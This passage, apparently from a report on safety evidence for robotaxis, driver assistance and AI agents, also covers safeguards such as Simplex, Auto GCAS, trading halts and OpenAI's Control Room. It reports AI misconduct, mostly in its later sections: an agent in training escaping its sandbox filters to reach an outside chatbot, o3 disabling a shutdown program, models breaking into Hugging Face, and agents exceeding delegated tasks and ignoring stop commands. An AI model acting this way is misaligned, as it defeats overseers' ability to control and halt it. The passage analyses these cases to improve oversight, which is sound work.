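Jang avoids the problem by comparing the kinds of crash each group has, which requires no mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers (0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definitions), as did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit other vehicles. Among human drivers, the two are equally common. These results cannot show whether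 a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. A language model sorted the crashes by type, with 74% accuracy where Jang could check it. Its errors would, if anything, have made the difference in single-vehicle crashes look smaller than it is, but the result for turning crashes depends more on the model's classifications.

Jang also found two ways the federal data can mislead researchers. Companies towed their own cars in 791 crashes in which nobody towed the other vehicle, while the other vehicle needed a tow in only 159. Operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even after light damage, so treating towing as a sign of severity overstates how bad these crashes were. Companies also record the driver type differently. For cars with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" and Cruise entered "remote", so a search for "none" in the records for 2021 to 2024 returns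 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

The label "remote" also covers both people who steer a car from a distance and people who only advise its software, which makes it hard to count the crashes that remote staff cause. Tesla filed its first report with this label in 2026 (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end road in Houston, and a remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles an hour. Two earlier Tesla crashes, in July 2025 and January 2026, also happened after remote staff intervened. The Houston crash was trivial, but it shows that remote intervention carries its own risks, which the public data are too coarse to measure.

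### How many miles would show fewer deaths?

Deaths are too rare for Waymo's mileage to settle much. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the requirement in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be

e^(−0.0000000109 × n)

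This chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A fleet that drives that far without a death has therefore shown with 95% confidence that it does better than human drivers. The same reasoning gives the distance required if some people do die:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence of a lower rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

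Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, Zipper reports, though they were not directly responsible for either. If each crash counts as one death, Waymo needs at least 578 million miles. It has driven 271 million, which would almost be enough if nobody had died.

Waymo's record of two deaths in 127 million miles is too small to show whether its death rate is worse than that of the average driver, who goes about 80 million miles per death. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and concluded that it was worse, but a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have two or more deaths over that distance 47% of the time. The two rates also count miles differently. When two human drivers crash and one person dies, the national rate includes the miles of both vehicles, whereas Waymo's rate includes only its own miles, even when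 the crash involves another vehicle. Waymo accepts that it cannot yet draw conclusions about deaths, and Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

Koopman also wants companies to "reset the odometer" after each major software update, since an old record may not apply to the new software. Restarting the count is more practical for injuries than for deaths. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show an improvement. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week could drive that far in three weeks. Showing an improvement in deaths would take at least 55 weeks, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then.

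### Driver assistance

The evidence is weaker for cars that steer and brake while a person watches. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported no convincing evidence from Nissan and BMW cars that this partial automation prevents crashes. By contrast, automatic emergency braking, which does one narrow job, cuts crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead by about half.

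Manufacturers' figures for crashes per mile can make driver assistance look safer than it is, because people use it mostly on easy roads. Suppose drivers have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 4 in cities, and the assistance makes no difference to either. If 90% of assisted miles and 30% of unassisted miles are on motorways, the rates will be:

Assisted: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles
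Unassisted: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 crashes per million miles

The driver assistance appears to prevent 58% of crashes even though it prevents none. A fair comparison would need the miles driven on each type of road, and a rule for attributing a crash to the driver or the system when the driver takes over seconds before impact.

Without good crash rates, much of the public evidence consists of single crashes, and companies can withhold the details. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and both drivers died when other vehicles hit the cars from behind. According to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, the company's reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged. But Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software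 or the drivers stopped the cars.

### 695 incidents with AI agents

AI agents have no equivalent of the crash reports that robotaxi companies must file. The largest study of agents' failures in use, published by Wang and colleagues in November 2026, relies on two public catalogues of press reports, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Wang and colleagues, whose accounts of the Replit and Kiro incidents appear above, started with 3,754 records from these catalogues. They searched by product name, by the catalogues' own "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the original reports and excluded 255 cases that did not involve an agent, caused no harm, or did not arise between an agent and a person. The remaining 695 cases date from 2016 to 2026.

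Two researchers developed the categories from a random sample of 200 incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. They coded an incident as low autonomy if the user took part in each step, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched. An incident could fall under several failure modes.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
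| Unclear whether, or in what role, an AI is acting | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| User cannot see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| User cannot easily pause or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| Problem is visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 |
| Attempt to stop or take over fails | 25 | 17 |
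| Nobody can undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| User becomes dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 failure modes occurred at both low and high autonomy. In one mode, a user tries to stop an agent and fails. At low autonomy, this might be a chatbot that keeps making sexual advances after the user objects. At high autonomy, an agent kept deleting a woman's emails while she sent it stop commands from her phone. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and she lost more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues conclude that making an agent less autonomous changes how it fails but does not eliminate any type of failure.

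That conclusion depends partly on how the categories were built. Low-autonomy cases made up 65% of the collection, so the categories may fit those cases best and the rest less well. A collection of mostly autonomous agents might have produced a different list. The "high" group also combines users who approved a plan beforehand with users who saw only a summary afterwards, although only those who approved a plan had a chance to prevent the harm.

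The counts don't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed. They also leave out many failures. When the researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 relevant incidents in the two catalogues. The catalogues are also incomplete. In a sample of incidents with "agent" in the title, one catalogue listed 20, the other listed 16, and only 6 appeared in both. If each catalogue had found its cases independently, there would be about 53 such incidents (20 × 16 ÷ 6), and the two catalogues together listed 30 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both rely on the same kinds of news coverage and neither can list failures that companies did not disclose.

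Readers can still draw the wrong conclusion if they treat these numbers as rates. The table has 54 high-autonomy cases in which people saw a problem too late, and 6 low-autonomy ones. Agents acting faster than people can respond could explain the difference. But journalists may also prefer stories about agents that destroy a database in seconds, and most of the high-autonomy cases are recent.

### How often people approve and interrupt

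Companies that run agents hold some of the missing data. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which examined how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

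These users seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop, letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a sensible use of their attention. Some of the change could also come from users dropping out, because those who distrusted the agent or had bad results may have quit long before their 750th session. The study also cannot show whether people interrupted at the right moments. An interruption might prevent a disaster or just add a detail the user forgot to mention.

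Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they receive. Users may be reviewing requests carefully and finding little to reject, or they may be approving them out of habit. To find out which, a company would need to know how many of the harmful requests users rejected. It could estimate this by planting a few harmless but clearly wrong requests, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners.

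### Skill loss among endoscopists

Everyday records can also show how months of working with AI affect people, which short experiments cannot. Four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths during colonoscopies at the end of 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

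The doctors may have come to depend on the software and searched less carefully without it. The study was observational, however, so the decline could have other causes. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and some critics doubted that experienced doctors could lose so much skill in three months.

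These doubts are also supported by the detection rate in examinations with the software, which found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That rate is higher than in unaided examinations from the same period but lower than in unaided examinations before the software was introduced. Either the doctors lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else lowered detection in all the later examinations. A trial that introduced the software at randomly chosen centres, and kept testing doctors without it at every centre, could distinguish between these explanations.

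### A good average and a rare mass failure

A system with an excellent average safety record can still fail in many places at once. Waymo's figures imply that its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. If 4,000 cars each drive 150 miles a day, the fleet covers 600,000 miles and avoids nearly two injury crashes daily. If a faulty update caused one car in ten to injure someone on the same day, those 400 crashes would cancel about seven months of benefit. The fleet would keep about 94% of its benefit if such a day came once a decade, but it would cause more injury crashes than it prevented if such a day came twice a year.

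The average safety record per mile is a poor guide to the risk of many vehicles failing at once, because that risk depends on how often updates, storms and power cuts occur rather than on how far the vehicles drive.

Crash statistics also leave out harm caused by delays, such as a patient getting worse while waiting for an ambulance. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's stalled cars held up ambulances and fire engines. Walford reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA gave robotaxi developers until the end of the month to stop their cars obstructing emergency crews. To track this problem, a regulator would need to count the emergency vehicles blocked and the minutes they lost, on the worst day as well as on average.

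## Trials of mechanisms that stop or limit a failing system

A safety record takes years to build, but engineers can test a safeguard much sooner by making a system fail on purpose. They can leave mines in a field and count how many are still active after their timers expire, or fly a jet towards a hillside to see whether it pulls up on its own. Some safeguards have also faced real failures, and not all worked as well as their designers expected.

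### Mines that switch themselves off

A self-destructing mine blows itself up when a timer runs out. A self-deactivating mine stops working when it has used up a part it needs, usually its battery. A 1996 protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires both features in anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. No more than 10% of the mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as mines after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, battery exhaustion has to disable 99% of those within 120 days to meet the second limit (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

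This combination protects people better than two timers would. In a mine with an electric fuse, a flat battery may stop the timer from destroying the mine, but it also stops the mine from exploding when someone steps on it.

US forces scattered about 118,000 such mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Department claimed a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which would have left about 12 unexploded. But a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office cites a contractor who found well over a thousand unexploded mines while clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield. Even 1,000 would be 0.8% of the mines used, more than 80 times the claimed rate.

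Most of these mines were probably no longer able to explode. Some may never have armed, so their timers would not have started, and the batteries in the others would have run down. But a clearance worker can't tell this by looking and has to treat each mine as live. Self-deactivation therefore protects people who step on a mine by accident more than it speeds up clearance.

Some newer mines can be switched off remotely. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, compares them with PARM, a German anti-tank mine that fires from the roadside when a heavy vehicle presses on a fibre-optic cable. PARM switches itself off after a set period, but nobody can disarm it from a distance before then. A heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might set it off. Remote control would let an army open the road to civilians or its own vehicles and make later clearance easier.

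Sauer also asks what such a mine should do if it loses its radio link. If it stays live, no one can control it, although a timer, which needs no link, limits the danger. Deactivating the mine would give the enemy a good reason to jam the signal. Sauer gives no failure rates for remote disarming, and the Gulf War figures are a reason to be wary of rates that come only from a manufacturer or an army.

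### A simple controller behind a complex one

A timer cannot help when a system has to keep working. For such systems, the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed the Simplex architecture, which he described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Complex software runs the system most of the time, and a much simpler controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, takes over before the complex software can cause an accident. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software and a backup based on the older 747's.

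The rule for switching between them works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates the worst state the system could reach before the next check.
3. The monitor tests whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.
5. The complex controller gets control back only when the system is well clear of danger, so that the two don't keep swapping.

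Suppose a car is heading for a stationary lorry at 20 metres a second. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the car can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared and brake at 6. The worst case is that the complex software accelerates as hard as it can until the next check:

Distance before the next check: 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 metres
Stopping distance from the new speed: 20.3² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 34.3 metres

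The monitor therefore lets the complex software drive until the gap is about to fall below 36.4 metres, then brakes. It does this whether the software is accelerating because of a programming error, a misclassified object or a badly trained neural network, so nobody has to find every flaw in the software.

For a system with many variables, such as an aircraft, engineers look for a function V(x) of its state x that behaves rather like energy. They choose a limit c so that the simple controller lowers V from any state where V(x) ≤ c. If the system is inside that region when the simple controller takes over, it will stay there.

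Sha also describes a laboratory where people could send their own control programs over the internet to balance a real pendulum upright. If a program was about to let the pendulum fall, the simple controller took over. Engineers now call such designs run-time assurance, and ASTM published a standard for using them in drones in 2017.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the road in the example is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the monitor will still wait until the car is 36.4 metres from the lorry before braking, and the car will hit the lorry at about 14 metres a second. A faulty sensor can give wrong data to both the monitor and the complex software. The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. Cruise's pull-over was meant as a safe fallback, but the software had the wrong location for the woman.

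Simplex is harder to apply to an AI agent because engineers need to define the unsafe states in advance. They can do this for the distance to a lorry or a spending limit, but nobody can write an equation for a rule such as "do not delete anything the user would have wanted to keep".

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses much the same design, but with a pilot as the complex controller. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have fainted, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

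The system predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment when the jet can still escape, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it. A student pilot at an Arizona training squadron fainted during a hard manoeuvre. The system began to pull up, and the student woke in time to help.

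Air Combat Command reports that by the autumn of 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below 0.18%. But the testers chose the situations, so the figure is weak evidence about emergencies they didn't think of.

Published counts of the aircraft saved differ, probably in part because they date from different times. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The highest count, 12 F-16s and three F-22s, comes from The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. None of these counts includes crashes the system failed to prevent, so they cannot give a success rate. The laboratory estimates that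 the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 crashes.

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System ranked preventing crashes third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot's mission. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise puts avoiding nuisance warnings ahead of recovering the aircraft. This order suits fighter pilots, who often fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a system that kept pulling them up. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied test pilots' trust in the system, use the term "nuisance budget".

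Such a budget has to be very small because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 flights a year and two of them would end in a collision with the ground. If the system intervenes needlessly on one flight in 1,000, pilots will experience 100 needless pull-ups for every two rescues. To have only as many needless pull-ups as rescues, it could intervene needlessly on just one flight in 50,000. Waiting until the last moment reduces needless pull-ups, since a pilot who is awake and in control will usually have turned away by then. But it also leaves less room for error in the aircraft's navigation or its digital terrain map, both of which the system relies on, according to Lockheed Martin.

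Auto GCAS and Boeing's MCAS both follow a fixed rule that moves an aircraft without the pilot's command. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down based on readings from one sensor, and the first crew to crash had never heard of it. Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft away from the ground, and its pilots know about it. A needless pull-up can cause trouble, for example if another jet is flying just above, but usually it only wastes a few seconds of the pilot's time and is annoying.

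According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the system is on all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. Aviation Week reports that the Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Pauses in trading

Stock exchanges, unlike aircraft in flight, can stop for a few minutes. After the flash crash of 2010, US regulators introduced a price band for each share. For large companies, the band is normally 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If trading is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchanges halt trading in that share for five minutes.

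On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, this rule halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to Securities and Exchange Commission staff. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many of the shares in the baskets had halted or had not started trading, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and many stopped buying. Some funds fell by a third or more while the shares they held fell by less than a tenth.

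Each halt followed its rule, but halting one share removed information that traders needed to price another, much as each firm's prudent pause had removed buyers in 2010. Trading in each affected share or fund halted nearly three times on average.

Researchers disagree about whether halts calm markets. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with similar price movements that had not led to a halt. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher than in the comparison cases, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The halts may have made trading more turbulent, but the exchange may also have halted the shares with the most dramatic news, and comparing similar price movements would not fully correct for that.

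A halt can also cause a rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. Because the two thresholds were close together, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do so quickly. On 7 January, the market fell 5% in the first 15 minutes, and when it reopened the fall reached 7% almost at once. Regulators dropped the rule that evening.

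In the United States, trading halts across the whole market when prices fall by 7%, 13% or 20%. In March 2020, the market reached the first threshold on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. It never reached the second, though on three of those days it closed below the level that had triggered the halt. An industry working group found no significant magnet effect, but the group included the exchanges that run the halts. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them. Overall, the evidence suggests that halts do least harm when they stop all trading at once and leave plenty of room before the next threshold.

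### Stopping an AI agent

Developers can make an AI agent wait for approval, restrict what it can access, make its actions reversible or halt it from outside. How much approval an agent needs depends partly on whether anyone can undo its actions.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding when to deploy an AI system, sorts an agent's actions by how easily someone could undo them. The examples here are illustrative:

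| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect outside the agent | Summarising a file |
| R1 | Software can reverse it automatically | Editing a document that keeps old versions |
| R2 | Reversible with effort or compensation | Paying a supplier twice |
| R3 | Irreversible | Sending private data to a stranger |

A company would then choose the class at which the agent must ask a person for approval. If it requires approval only for R3, its staff will see far fewer requests and may read them more carefully. But an action's class depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is R1 if there is a backup and R3 if there isn't. The agent in the Replit case was wrong about whether there was a backup.

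Approval and access limits can both fail in unforeseen ways, so developers also need to be able to halt an agent. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had to do this on 20 September 2026. An agent in training had found a gap in the filters around its test environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

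OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which came out on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards since then, including a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that this system covers every research job that draws on a model, and that model output stops if the system itself goes down. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives more detail but says that coverage of jobs outside frontier research was still expanding. It describes these steps:

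1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or, if the risk is high enough, pauses the job.
3. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
4. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks its permission and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because that software keeps a temporary copy of each job's permission, and a cancelled job can keep running until the copy expires. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

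### What can an agent do in 35 seconds?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the models took more than 17,000 actions in one weekend. Spread over 48 hours, that is about six a minute. At that rate, the models would have taken three or four actions in 35 seconds, and about 950 in the 162 minutes between the first successful question and the end of the run in September.

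Three or four actions are few enough for someone to review afterwards, but one may be enough to delete a database or publish a password. The rate can also rise above the average in bursts, because an agent can write a program that acts far faster than the agent does. Knight Capital's software made about 1,500 trades a second, which would be more than 50,000 in 35 seconds. Refusing the agent further output doesn't by itself stop a program that is already running. Halting an agent properly therefore also means shutting down the computers it has been using, and by then some of its work may be on somebody else's computers.

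The 35 seconds also begin only when someone, or the monitoring system, decides to stop the job. According to TechSpot, before OpenAI announced Control Room, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if staff could not rule out a real breach within another 30. At the Hugging Face rate, about 350 actions would occur in that hour. Stopping the job instantly instead of in 35 seconds would prevent only three or four actions, so faster detection and decisions would help much more. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored.

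A stop mechanism should also be out of the agent's reach. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the program in 7 of 100. The model could edit the shutdown program in this experiment. Control Room's design avoids this by rejecting output from outside the job.

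Some problems can be handled without a complete stop. Herrmann recommends interventions that end automatically after a set time or a particular event, so that the user can't forget to restore the normal setting. The Patriot batteries that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had a temporary safeguard that didn't end automatically, and it failed when somebody lost track of the settings. For an agent, an intervention that ends automatically might be a one-hour ban on sending email. But if the danger lasts longer than an hour, such a ban is worse than one that a person has to lift.

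### Testing the overseer with planted errors

All these arrangements involve a person, even if only to decide whether an alert is real. Srivastava proposes that a company should get no credit for human oversight until it has tested that oversight. The tester plants errors among the cases that overseers handle, at a realistic workload, and records how many they catch, how often they intervene wrongly and how quickly they pass a problem on. Oversight automatically fails the test if the overseer has no power to block or reverse the system's action. For high-consequence uses, someone outside the team that runs the system must do the measuring. This is a more exact version of Green's demand that agencies show their form of oversight works.

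Catching an error is only part of the job. Srivastava breaks the chance of containing a failure into three factors:

chance of containment = d × t × c

Here d is the chance that someone detects the failure, t the chance that they then act in time, and c the chance that the action works. If overseers detect 90% of failures, act in time on 80% of those and succeed in 90% of those attempts, they contain about 65% of failures (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). A company that measured only detection would report 90%. In OpenAI's September incident, detection took minutes and most of the delay came afterwards.

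The remaining 35% of failures will cause 35% of the harm only if overseers are equally good at containing dangerous and trivial failures. If they mostly contain trivial ones, more than 35% of the harm will remain.

These tests need many planted errors. If an overseer catches all of 29 planted errors, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% requires catching all of 299, and below 0.1% requires catching all of 2,995. If the overseer reviews 200 requests a day and two of them contain planted errors, these tests would take about three weeks, seven months and six years of working days, respectively.

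Planting more errors would speed up the test but make it less realistic. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful, planting one in 100 already makes harmful requests about a hundred times more common, which makes people more likely to notice them. The result would therefore hold only while the planting continued, though an employer could continue it indefinitely. However, testers can only plant errors they have thought of, and they need a way to block any planted request that somebody approves.

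Srivastava proposes the method but has not tried it on a real system. The worked example is an invented refund agent, and none of the seven hypotheses about the method's benefits has test results yet. The basic argument for planted errors is that approval rates alone cannot show whether people are checking, and it doesn't depend on those hypotheses.

### Speed, independence and whether it is safe to stop

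| Mechanism | Speed | What it may share with the failing system | Is its action safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine timer | Days or weeks, with nobody reacting | The battery | Usually, though self-destruction can hurt people nearby |
| Simplex | The next check, often a fraction of a second | Sensors | Only if the simple controller has a safe move |
| Auto GCAS | The last moment before escape becomes impossible | Navigation data | Usually |
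| Halt in a single share | 15 seconds at the edge of the band | Prices of related shares | Depends on what else has halted |
| Control Room | Up to 35 seconds after a decision | The company's own computer network | Yes for most research jobs |
| Human approval | As long as the person takes | The agent's description of its own action | Usually, unless waiting does harm |

A faster mechanism must follow a rule that someone wrote beforehand, because there is no time to consult anybody. Auto GCAS can act that fast because the ground is easy to define and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A trading halt is slower and leaves people to make the difficult judgement of what the shares are worth.

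Two safeguards give much less protection if the same cause can disable both. Suppose one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%. If they fail independently, both will fail together 2% of the time. If the first fails only when the second does, both will fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than having the first alone. Srivastava proposes that companies assume the worse figure until a test shows otherwise. The hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 were nearly independent of the software, since they stopped the beam whatever the software did. A person who approves an agent's action after reading only the agent's own summary is not close to independent, since they rely on the agent to describe the action correctly.

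The mechanisms also differ in what danger remains after they work. Operators can stop a nuclear chain reaction within seconds, but a reactor that was producing 2,700 megawatts of heat still produces roughly 180 megawatts just after shutdown and about 40 an hour later. The shutdown is safe only if cooling continues, which it did not at Three Mile Island. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its safeguard has to put it back on a stable path and return control to someone who can fly it. A car can stop, but whether it should depends on what is behind and underneath it.

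AI agents vary more than any of these systems in how safely they can be stopped. Stopping an agent that is summarising documents does no harm, and the same is true of most training runs, which is why OpenAI can use a system that blocks output whenever it breaks down. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server could do harm, as it could with the aircraft. Its designers would need to give it a safe way to stop, for example by keeping the old records until somebody has checked the new ones.
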